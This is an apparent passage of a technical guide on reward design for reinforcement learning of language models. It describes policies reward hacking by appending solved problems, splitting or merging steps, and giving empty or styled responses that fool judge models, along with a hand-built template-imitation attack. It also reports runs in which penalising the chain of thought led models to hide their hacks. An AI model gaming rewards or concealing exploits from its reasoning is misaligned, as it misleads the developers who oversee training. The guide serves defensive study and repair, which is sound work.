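If correctness and format each have a weight of 1, a wrong answer in the tags gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer without them. In a group of eight with four of each, every advantage is therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from the four right answers. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format, the right answers in that group get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

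Negative numbers make a scheme look stricter than it is, because GRPO compares each reward only with the others in the group. Xie and colleagues give a wrong answer in good format −0.5, which sounds like a punishment. But that is 42% of the way from their worst reward to their best, not much less than the 50% under equal weights. On a question that the policy can't solve, GRPO would magnify this reward for a tidy wrong answer, as it does PyTorch's small format bonus. (Xie and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, so this illustrates the reward rather than their run.)

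The gate removes this incentive, and it amounts to multiplying a format score by a correctness score. If F is 1 for a valid format and A is 1 for a correct answer, and both are otherwise 0, then the reward in *ToTRL* equals 2FA − 1. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so it would make almost exactly the same updates from FA alone. The practical advantage of a gate is that malformed text never reaches the grader.

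Shu and colleagues compare their product to a logical AND. A policy that skips the reasoning on a hard question and guesses correctly gets a judging score of 0, so it loses the whole 0.9. But the thinking score is the average of three yes-or-no checks, so a right answer whose reasoning fails one check still gets 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.7. The 0.1 for format tags is also outside the product, so plain GRPO would still magnify it on questions the policy can't solve.

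An added format bonus stops mattering once every response complies, because the whole group then receives the same bonus. The danger is greatest while the policy is still learning the format, which is when accuracy collapsed in the format-only run.

### What a gate costs at the start

A gate gives no reward to a right answer in the wrong layout, so early in training it can leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. Suppose 5% of the first responses pass the format check, 20% have the right answer, and the two are independent. Only 1% of responses then get through the gate with a right answer. With eight responses per question, the chance that at least one does is

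1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

The other 92.3% of questions produce no update. The advantage formula in *ToTRL* subtracts the average reward of the other responses, so when every response in a group scores −1, every advantage is also zero.

If the format and correctness rewards were added with equal weights, about 34% of questions would produce an update with an extractor that read only tagged answers, and about 89% with one that read answers anywhere. Many of those updates would teach only the format, but the policy still needs to learn it. The gate's disadvantage shrinks as compliance rises. At 90% compliance and the same 20% accuracy, 80% of questions produce an update even with the gate.

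The starting model therefore matters. Xie and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the required format. Penalising some of its formatting habits did not fully solve the problem, and they chose a different model.

They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, which makes the format much easier for an untrained model to follow. The response then lacks that tag, so the checker has to add it back before counting tags. Otherwise, the rule that each tag must appear exactly once will reject every response.

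Shu and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model on 400,000 examples in the required format before reinforcement learning. Either approach seems safer than a warm-up phase that rewards only format. In the arithmetic run, the model reached 97% format compliance within 20 steps, but by then it had lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

### Cutting the response in two

The code that separates the reasoning from the answer can fail even when the format rules are sensible. If a response reaches its length limit before the closing reasoning tag, a parser that looks for the text after that tag finds nothing. If the parser then falls back on the whole response, the grader may receive an intermediate number, as in the evaluation that Verma describes. Using a placeholder instead of the whole response, like the one in NVIDIA's verifier, is safer.

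A response can also contain two closing tags. If the parser cuts at the first, everything after it counts as the answer, including any further reasoning. If it cuts at the last, the policy can give one answer, then a different one, and have only the text after the last tag graded. The exactly-once rule rejects both cases. It also rejects a legitimate response that mentions the tag in its reasoning, but a policy can easily learn not to mention it.

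Where the pipeline separates reasoning from the answer also determines which text a reward or penalty applies to. Xie and colleagues deliberately score the reasoning by requiring it to be genuine, and Shu and colleagues do so by sending it to a judge model. This discourages empty reasoning, but it also encourages the policy to write whatever scores well. That is a serious drawback for anyone who reads the reasoning to find out whether the policy is exploiting the reward, because a policy that loses reward for describing an exploit may stop describing it instead of giving it up.

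### Penalties that reached the reasoning by accident

Google observed some of the latter in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to Argon or any other production model.

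During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

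If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone counting only the openly discussed hacks would have concluded that hacking fell by about 10%.

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar errors in training their production models. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

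*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a separate, much smaller error near the end of Opus 4.6's training and suggests two checks that could have caught such errors. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

One check is to read a random sample of the exact text that the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, only about one in 4,000 random samples of 100 episodes will contain none of them. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

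The other check is to change only the reasoning in a response and see whether the reward changes. This can run automatically on every environment, and it matters because exposed reasoning affects training only if the reward depends on it. A commenter on the post argued that the reward didn't depend on the reasoning in Anthropic's case, because code that checks whether a task is complete doesn't use it. That may be true of some of the episodes, but Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning also went to preference models, which score how good a response is.

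OpenAI accidentally gave judge models the reasoning of several recent models during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This happened in 1.5% of the scored responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the error with an automated scan of past training runs. It found no easily measured effect on the judges' scores, and its measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant.

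Redwood Research accepts this as moderately strong evidence that the error did little harm, but points out that the evidence can't rule out rare effects. If the policy had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected responses and lost reward each time, that would be about 15 in every million responses. That is too few to shift the average scores, but in a large enough run the policy might still learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning.

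The ticket pipeline's single parser returns the reasoning and the answer as separate fields, which would prevent this kind of error if the grader received only the answer. The format checker still needs the positions of the tags, but it doesn't need to score the text between the reasoning tags.

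## Dividing a response into steps or claims

Some designers score the reasoning one step at a time with a process reward model. An outcome reward gives every token in a failed solution the same negative advantage, even if nine of its ten steps were right. Training with a process reward model can, in principle, make only the bad step less likely.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a process reward model as a function that takes a response and returns a list of pieces of that response, each paired with a reward. By this definition, dividing a response into steps is part of computing the reward, yet the policy often determines where the steps begin and end. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) and the pipeline in *Stop Summation* start a new step at every blank line, while *ScalePRM* uses step tags that the policy learned to write in an earlier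 round of fine-tuning. In all three, the policy can change the number of steps in a solution without changing the mathematics.

### Four rewards built from step verdicts

The process reward model in *ScalePRM* is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes a review of each solution. Without a reference answer, it judges each step correct or incorrect and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. *ScalePRM* uses this model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions per problem, and compares four rewards. Let n be the number of steps, k the number judged correct, and y the final verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no).

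- **Process-aware:** reward = y.
- **Step-augmented:** reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.
- **Selective advantage:** compute the advantage from y, then set it to zero on correct steps of below-average solutions and on incorrect steps of above-average ones.
- **Global step-reward:** advantage = 0.8 × (advantage from y) + 0.2 × (step advantage). Each step earns +1/n if correct and −1/n if not. Training standardises these numbers over all the steps in the group, then adds them up from the current step to the end of the solution.

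A badly formatted response gets 0 under the first two formulas, and the other two build on the first.

### Appending, splitting and merging

When the reward used the final verdict without a format check, the policy learned to append a problem it could already solve. One response answered a question about a morning walk with 2.5 instead of the correct answer, 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and earned full reward. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero.

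Under the step-augmented reward, the policy split its work into more and more steps. One problem was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the policy solved it in 19 steps, and at training step 270 it took 39 to reach the same correct answer. The later solution used nine steps to convert the two numbers, up from two.

A solution with no marked errors earns 1.0 at any length, so splitting pays only when the process reward model marks a step wrong. Suppose a solution fails and has one bad step:

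- with 5 steps, it earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32
- with 39 steps, it earns 0.4 × 38/39 ≈ 0.39

The difference is small, but GRPO magnifies it as it does a small format bonus. If all 16 solutions fail this way and only one has 39 steps, that solution gets an advantage of about +3.9.

This happened even though the formula never ranks a failed solution above a successful one, since failures earn at most 0.4 and successes at least 0.6. *PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among finished solutions, similarly lets step scores affect the ranking only among solutions with the same verdict. That safeguard may be enough for choosing a solution, but in training, every solution in a group can have the same verdict, and the step scores then determine the entire update.

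Selective advantage cancels the negative advantage on every step judged correct. It led to even more splitting, because the process reward model marked few errors in very long solutions. If a failed solution has 39 equally long steps and only one is marked as an error, training discourages only 1/39 of the text.

The global step-reward had the opposite effect, and the policy put whole solutions in a single step. Suppose 15 solutions have ten steps each, the sixteenth has one, and the model judges every step correct. Each of the 150 short steps earns 0.1 and the long one earns 1. After standardising, the long step gets a step advantage of about +12.2, while the first step of every other solution gets about −0.8. Training therefore favours the undivided solution, even though none of the 16 contains an error.

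| Exploit | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appending a solved problem | Require one answer tag, one box and no text after the answer | Right answers in another layout earn nothing |
| Splitting steps | Reward only the final verdict | No separate credit for individual steps |
| Splitting or merging steps | Penalise unsuitable step counts | Someone has to decide how many steps a problem needs |

Giving up step-level credit seems to reduce performance only slightly. Averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME, the process-aware reward reached 41.1%, the global step-reward 41.2% and selective advantage 44.0%. The step-augmented reward did worst of the four. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the three-point lead of selective advantage is weak evidence that its added complexity is worthwhile.

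### Replacing the sum with a minimum

The process reward model in *Stop Summation* gives each step a number instead of a written verdict. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards, so a solution with more high-scoring steps can earn more credit. In one wrong solution, the first three steps described a plan and the next six carried it out. Summing the rewards made the planning more likely and the incorrect work less likely. Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. When asked to compute a trigonometric sum, one policy described seven steps but never calculated the value. Both runs that summed rewards collapsed at about training step 25.

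The researchers' method, PURE, instead credits a step with the lowest reward from that step onwards, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. Extra good steps can't raise a minimum. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted average that gives bad steps far more weight:

score = Σ rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rᵢ/T)

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and T is a temperature that the designer sets. The approximation holds only if T is small. At T = 1, a response with one bad step (reward 0) and four good steps (reward 1 each) scores 0.60. With 38 good steps it scores 0.93, so splitting a response into more steps can again raise its score. At T = 0.1, which the researchers used, both scores are below 0.002.

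The minimum didn't prevent a second exploit, which involved the baseline. This is the amount that training subtracts from rewards to compare a response with the rest of its group. One version subtracted the group's average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.5, a response with one step ends up with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while one with ten steps ends up with 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5. The policy learned to avoid blank lines, so the segmenter treated a full page of working as one step. One such page gave √545 (about 23.3) as the length of a line in a triangle that is 30 units long. The researchers fixed this by subtracting the baseline once from each token's total instead of once per remaining step.

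The third exploit was to write no solution. By about training step 270 of a run that used only the process reward model, the policy had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step from the text so far, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. Taking the minimum step score makes this worse, because steps that the policy never writes can't lower the minimum.

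Reference answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems were enough to keep a run stable. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, combining these answers with step scores gave an average of 53.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a run that used reference answers on every problem and no step scores. About nine tenths of that gap comes from one competition set with 40 problems, but the combination also did best with two other starting models, so the gain probably isn't just luck.

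### Using step scores only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues restrict the use of the process reward model further. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, they train on correctness alone. They use step scores only if every answer is wrong, when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. They then credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, standardised across the group.

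They compared versions with and without this gate on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table averages the scores they report on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Correctness only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every question | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, on every question | 21.7% |
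| Sums of later step scores, only when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate matters much more than the formula behind it. VeriGate has a modest advantage of 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it gained 1.6 points over GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are relative, and much of the 20% comes from a large jump on one small benchmark.

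The gate also opens often. Before training, the smaller model got no right answers on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% in a harder dataset. Extraction errors can also open the gate when the extractor misses every right answer to a question. The process reward model then takes over on a question the policy has already solved.

When the gate is open, VeriGate uses the kind of sum that *Stop Summation* blames for collapse. If every step scores 0.8, the sum for the first step is 4 in a five-step solution and 31.2 in a 39-step solution. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if all the sums in a group are shifted or scaled by the same amount, but the proof doesn't cover a single response that has more steps than the others. Their runs did not collapse, but the smaller model could write only 512 tokens per response, which left little room to split a solution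 into more steps.

The ungated product had a different weakness, in that high-scoring wrong answers had more words and steps than low-scoring ones. Each added step lowers a product of numbers below 1, but the process reward model apparently gave long, highly structured text scores high enough to outweigh this effect.

### Counting claims in factual answers

Long factual answers raise the same problem, with claims in place of steps. FActScore, a widely used measure, has a language model break a text into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision:

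precision = F / T

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If six of an answer's ten claims are true, its precision is 60%. Adding ten rewordings of one true claim raises this to 16/20, or 80%, although the answer contains no new information and all its errors remain.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models to write biographies full of trivial claims (such as that the subject is a person) or repeated ones. They then scored the biographies with and without their fix.

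| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model, easily outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies with text that contained almost no information. Jiang and colleagues trained the models on examples of such text, so the result shows that the score can be exploited, but not that reinforcement learning would find the exploit unaided.

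CORE selects a subset of the claims before anything checks them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes most repetition. It also weights each claim c by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts about the subject:

weight(c) = −log P(c | trivial facts)

CORE then picks the permitted subset with the largest total weight. If it maximised the number of claims instead, it would favour the finest possible division. "She has excellent communication and interpersonal skills" would count as two claims, and a policy could raise its precision by dividing true sentences more finely than false ones. With the weights, CORE keeps the combined claim if its probability is lower than the product of its parts' probabilities. This also prevents a policy from hedging by asserting contradictory claims. An answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails would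 get 50% if each half counted separately, but it gets 0% as one claim.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the repair depends on the language models that estimate implication and probability. A simple text comparison would be even weaker. *Stop Summation* withheld reward from responses that a text-matching filter flagged as repetitive, and the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

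Removing duplicate claims changes scores little on ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) applied CORE to several claim-extraction methods, and all but one of the scores moved by no more than two percent. Removing duplicates therefore sacrifices little accuracy, but a test on ordinary answers would not reveal the need for it.

### What happened when factual precision became a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model with GRPO on scores from VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them with web searches. Optimising for precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers, because it is easier to get one fact right than fifty. Rewarding detail as well could produce irrelevant answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model said he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

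Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. A badly formatted response gets −1. The added 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the reward for very short answers, since one true claim alone earns 0.5 from this term while 50 true claims earn 0.98.

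Across six benchmarks, the trained model's rate of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. The judge still preferred its answers to the starting model's more than half the time. The factuality gains are large, but Chen and colleagues trained on a faster version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original. A weakness in how VeriScore counts claims could therefore raise both the training reward and the evaluation results.

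The formula doesn't discount repeated claims. If an answer restates ten true claims in new words and the extractor counts both versions, log(1 + F) rises by about 0.65 and the precision term rises slightly too. Only the relevance judge could penalize this repetition. Running CORE before counting F and T would address the problem directly, but it would require more model calls for every response.

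*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training. It also rewards general quality and penalises long or redundant answers. If a score counts how many items on a fixed checklist an answer covers, the policy can't change the total number of items, so it gains nothing by repeating an item or dividing it in two. But true and useful facts missing from the list earn no credit.

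### Boundaries the policy cannot set

The safest segmenter ignores any delimiter that the policy writes. It can remove blank lines and step tags before separate code or a separate model divides the text. The policy could still influence the division through its wording, but no longer just by inserting a delimiter.

Another option is to place boundaries where sampled responses diverge. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO does this implicitly if the loss averages over tokens and each batch gets one update. Suppose four responses begin with the same sentence and only one reaches the right answer. The combined update to that sentence is the same as if it had earned a step reward of 0.25, the average of the four responses' rewards. A policy can't move such a boundary by adding a blank line at the end of a sentence. But once a response differs from all the others, the rest of it counts as one step,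 however long it is.

Developers can test the step boundaries by making copies of a few hundred stored responses and changing only the delimiters. One copy of each response has its blank lines deleted, another has extra blank lines, and a third has the whole solution inside one step tag. The reward should be the same for every copy. The pipeline should also compare the number of step scores with the number of steps. *PRISM* counts a review as successful only if it has a readable score for every step before the final answer. A strict version of this check would have caught some of the merged solutions in *ScalePRM*, where the process reward model divided a single tagged step into several.

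### Scores that survive splitting and merging

Even when the steps are divided well, the way a pipeline combines their scores can reward the wrong thing. The table compares five ways of combining scores for a solution with one bad step, which scores 0.1, and good steps, which score 0.95 each. The bad step takes up a fifth of the text in both versions.

| Method | 5 steps | 39 steps | How the policy can gain |
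|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.93 | Splitting good steps |
| Sum | 3.9 | 36.2 | Adding steps |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.014 | Merging steps |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | Leaving out the bad step |
| Average weighted by length | 0.78 | 0.78 | Padding good steps with words |

If each new piece keeps the score of the original step, only the last two stay the same when the good steps are split. A learned model may not score the pieces that way. It might miss an error in a long merged step that it would have caught in a short one, so the test has to rerun the process reward model instead of reusing its old scores.

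To test the scorer, developers can take each stored response and split a correct step in two, merge two neighbouring steps, and add a reworded copy of a true claim. None of these changes should raise the reward by more than the scorer's normal variation. Failed responses are the most important to test, because small differences between them can determine the whole update. Developers can also replace the solution with an empty response or just "Thank you." If either scores higher than an honest failed attempt, the step scores need a correctness check alongside them.

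## Passing text to a judge model and reading its verdict

A judge model receives a response inside a template, a fixed text with gaps for the question, the response and usually a reference answer. The judge's tokenizer converts the filled template into tokens, and a parser extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Errors in any of these steps can produce a wrong reward even when the judge compares the answers correctly.

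In the best-documented training runs, though, the judge itself made the mistake. Even so, a simple check in the surrounding code, run before the judge, would have stopped several of the exploits.

### Adding a judge to a rule-based checker

Designers often add a judge because rules reject too many right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common rule-based verifiers and found that they missed a larger share of right answers from stronger models. One missed answer was 45°, where the reference was π/4.

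Their hybrid design sends an answer to a judge only if the rules reject it, as TinyV does. They paired Math-Verify with a general-purpose DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters. On one dataset, this raised the share of correct answers that were accepted from 93.5% to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% with the hybrid and 55.0% with the rules alone, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

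To improve the judge, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning in which its verdict had matched GPT-4o's. It then recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped. To find out why, they had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and this oracle reward was falling steeply.

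They repeated the experiment on two other datasets. The table also includes general-verifier, a judge that another team had fine-tuned for the same job. Each score is the best from its run.

| Training questions | Test | Rules only | Rules and their fine-tuned judge | Rules and general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
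| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% |

The policy had learned to exploit the judge by outputting either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the response was `{`. The judge interpreted the response as the set {0.3}, filling in the missing 0.3 from the reference answer in its prompt, and judged it correct on the grounds that a set with one element is equivalent to that element.

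Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make a judge easier to exploit. That may be true of their judge, but its prompt was also different. The untrained judge saw only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question but not that instruction. The runs with general-verifier also show that using a fine-tuned judge doesn't always lead to hacking.

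One recommendation is to use judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, because a response can steer the reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify works this way. During training against it, its reward never differed from the oracle reward by more than 0.004 at the reported checkpoints. But skipping the reasoning can't be enough by itself, since some judges that reply with a single word are very easy to fool.

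### Responses that contain no answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a failed training run. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, it answered 94.3% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with some version of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

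They then tested other judges on ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted the strings on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average over all strings and datasets | Highest for one string and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
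| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These are older models, and newer ones may do better. The rates also varied widely between strings, which the averages don't show. Claude's highest rate came from a single blank space on the MATH dataset, and general-verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems but rejected most of the other strings.

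Master-RM-7B is a judge the researchers retrained themselves. They took the 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM and added 20,000 bad ones. To make the bad responses, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the task, such as finding the mode, median and average of some donations. None of the ten test strings appeared in the new data. Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so the extra examples hadn't made it reject answers indiscriminately.

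A list of forbidden phrases would be a poor substitute for retraining. Zhao and colleagues easily found more strings that worked by searching about 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar to those already known. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions.

### Training runs that collapsed onto empty outputs

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, against a Qwen3-30B judge ten times on MATH problems and ten times on GSM8K. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses. Five of the MATH runs and three of the GSM8K runs collapsed.

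Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it had at least 200 false positives, which is only 2.5% of its responses. Two of the collapsed GSM8K runs had 236 and 275 false positives, and about 80% of their rewarded responses were still correct. The third had 5,629, and only 7.3% of its rewarded responses were correct. Across all 20 runs, 43% of the false positives came from this third run, and 88% were empty outputs.

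To harden the judge, they first searched for short strings that made it switch from "No" to "Yes". The search used text that a language model would be likely to write, because a policy might produce it too. They then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were examples it should reject, including many of these strings. None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge collapsed. The average number of false positives per MATH run fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. Empty false positives fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets.

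Some errors remained:

- About 12% of the MATH responses that the hardened judge rewarded were wrong.
- Two of the ten hardened MATH runs still ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words.
- A new search found 3,954 more strings. At least one of them fooled the hardened judge on 10.25% of questions, compared with 0.42% for the earlier test set. The new set was about seven times larger, which probably explains part of the increase.

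The true number of false positives may also be higher, because Li and colleagues counted a response as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, the same loose rule as in the "2+2" example.

They also trained against general-verifier, and all five of those runs collapsed. When a response stopped before giving an answer, the verifier generated one in its reasoning and then approved it. Huang and colleagues saw no hacking of the same verifier, but their policy was much larger and they prompted the verifier to compare an extracted answer. Either difference could explain the different results.

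### Checking for an answer before calling the judge

In all of these cases, the judge made an error that no competent human grader would make, but the pipeline can apply a fix before it calls the judge. Giving every empty response a reward of 0 without calling the judge would have removed 88% of the false positives in Li and colleagues' unprotected runs. The policy might then have learned to exploit something else, as the policies in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did when one string stopped working.

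The check therefore has to define what counts as an answer. If a question calls for a number, the pipeline can require at least one digit, which rules out both `{` and "Thought Process:". Random characters will usually include a digit, so the pipeline should also limit the answer's length or, better, require a strict numeric format. The check should remove invisible characters as well as spaces. Python's `strip()` leaves zero-width spaces, so a response that looks empty would pass.

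Non-answers are harder to filter out when the expected answer is in words. "Solution" is not an answer to most questions, but it could be the right one in a chemistry quiz. For such questions the pipeline can still require a separate answer field, but after that it relies on the judge.

### Judges that reward style or complexity

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that no test for an empty answer would catch. Su trained four models on four mixtures of questions, and the exploit appeared in one of the 16 runs. In that run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. At around step 400, the model's accuracy, as scored by the same kind of judge, rose from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, another factual test that was not part of the training.

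The policy had learned a style rather than the facts. Its responses used headings, bullet points, bold text and invented "Key context" sections. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Grading the same responses five times gave nearly the same score each time, so the judge's bias was consistent. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% seen during training.

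Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' responses in a similar style without changing their answers. This raised their scores by 7 to 13 points, or by 12 to 17 points when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The gains suggest that GPT-4o gives higher scores to structured text, but the reformatting models may also have corrected some answers. In that case, a stronger model would be expected to produce a larger gain, as GPT-5 did. Counting the responses that contained the reference answer before and after reformatting would have settled this.

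The judge failed here, but the policy could exploit it because the pipeline included the whole response in the judge's prompt. An extractor that passed on only a short final answer would have removed the headings and the invented context.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks for a one-word answer, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the old one had failed in only one of 16 runs.

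A judge can also fail when the text is too complicated for it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. One agent put increasingly complex code into the arguments of its tool calls until the judge made a mistake.

One verifier uses a language model judge only for flexible text, such as the body of a message, and checks fixed fields, such as identifiers, by exact matching. It also includes checks against hacking. On 450 hand-labelled agent runs, 99% of the runs it accepted were right, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging everything by itself. A designer could also reject code in a field meant for an ordinary message before the judge receives it.

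### The wording of the template

Results for Qwen2.5-72B suggest that the prompt template can matter a lot. The model accepted a lone comma on 35% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset, in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but accepted commas, braces and other single symbols only 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests. The questions came from different datasets, but the prompts probably explain more of the gap. Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question and required a one-word reply, while Huang and colleagues' prompt for untrained judges omitted the question and included an explicit instruction to reject nonsense.

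Zhao and colleagues tested one of these differences by removing the question from their own template. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate on the ten strings.

| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

One suggestion is that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and compares its own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. Withholding the question from the judge prevents this. This fix suits mathematics, where two expressions are usually equal or unequal regardless of the question. It is less suitable for answers that only make sense with the question, and it hardly helped on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions.

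Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts had mixed results. The average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which changing only the template shifted judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Any change to the template, even one that looks minor, therefore calls for new tests.

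### Responses that imitate the template

A template has to mark where the response begins and ends, and general-verifier's template does this with headings for the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. Li and colleagues wrote responses that repeated these headings with a second reference answer and a student answer that matched it. With ten variants of this attack, they fooled the verifier on 32 of 100 MATH questions and one of 100 GSM8K questions. They constructed the attacks themselves, and no policy had learned them in training.

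Here the interface is at fault, since nothing in the prompt distinguishes a heading that the designer wrote from one that the policy wrote. Designers can repair this in several ways:

- Reject any response that contains one of the template's own headings.
- Encode the response as a JSON string, so that line breaks and quotation marks inside it appear as escape codes.
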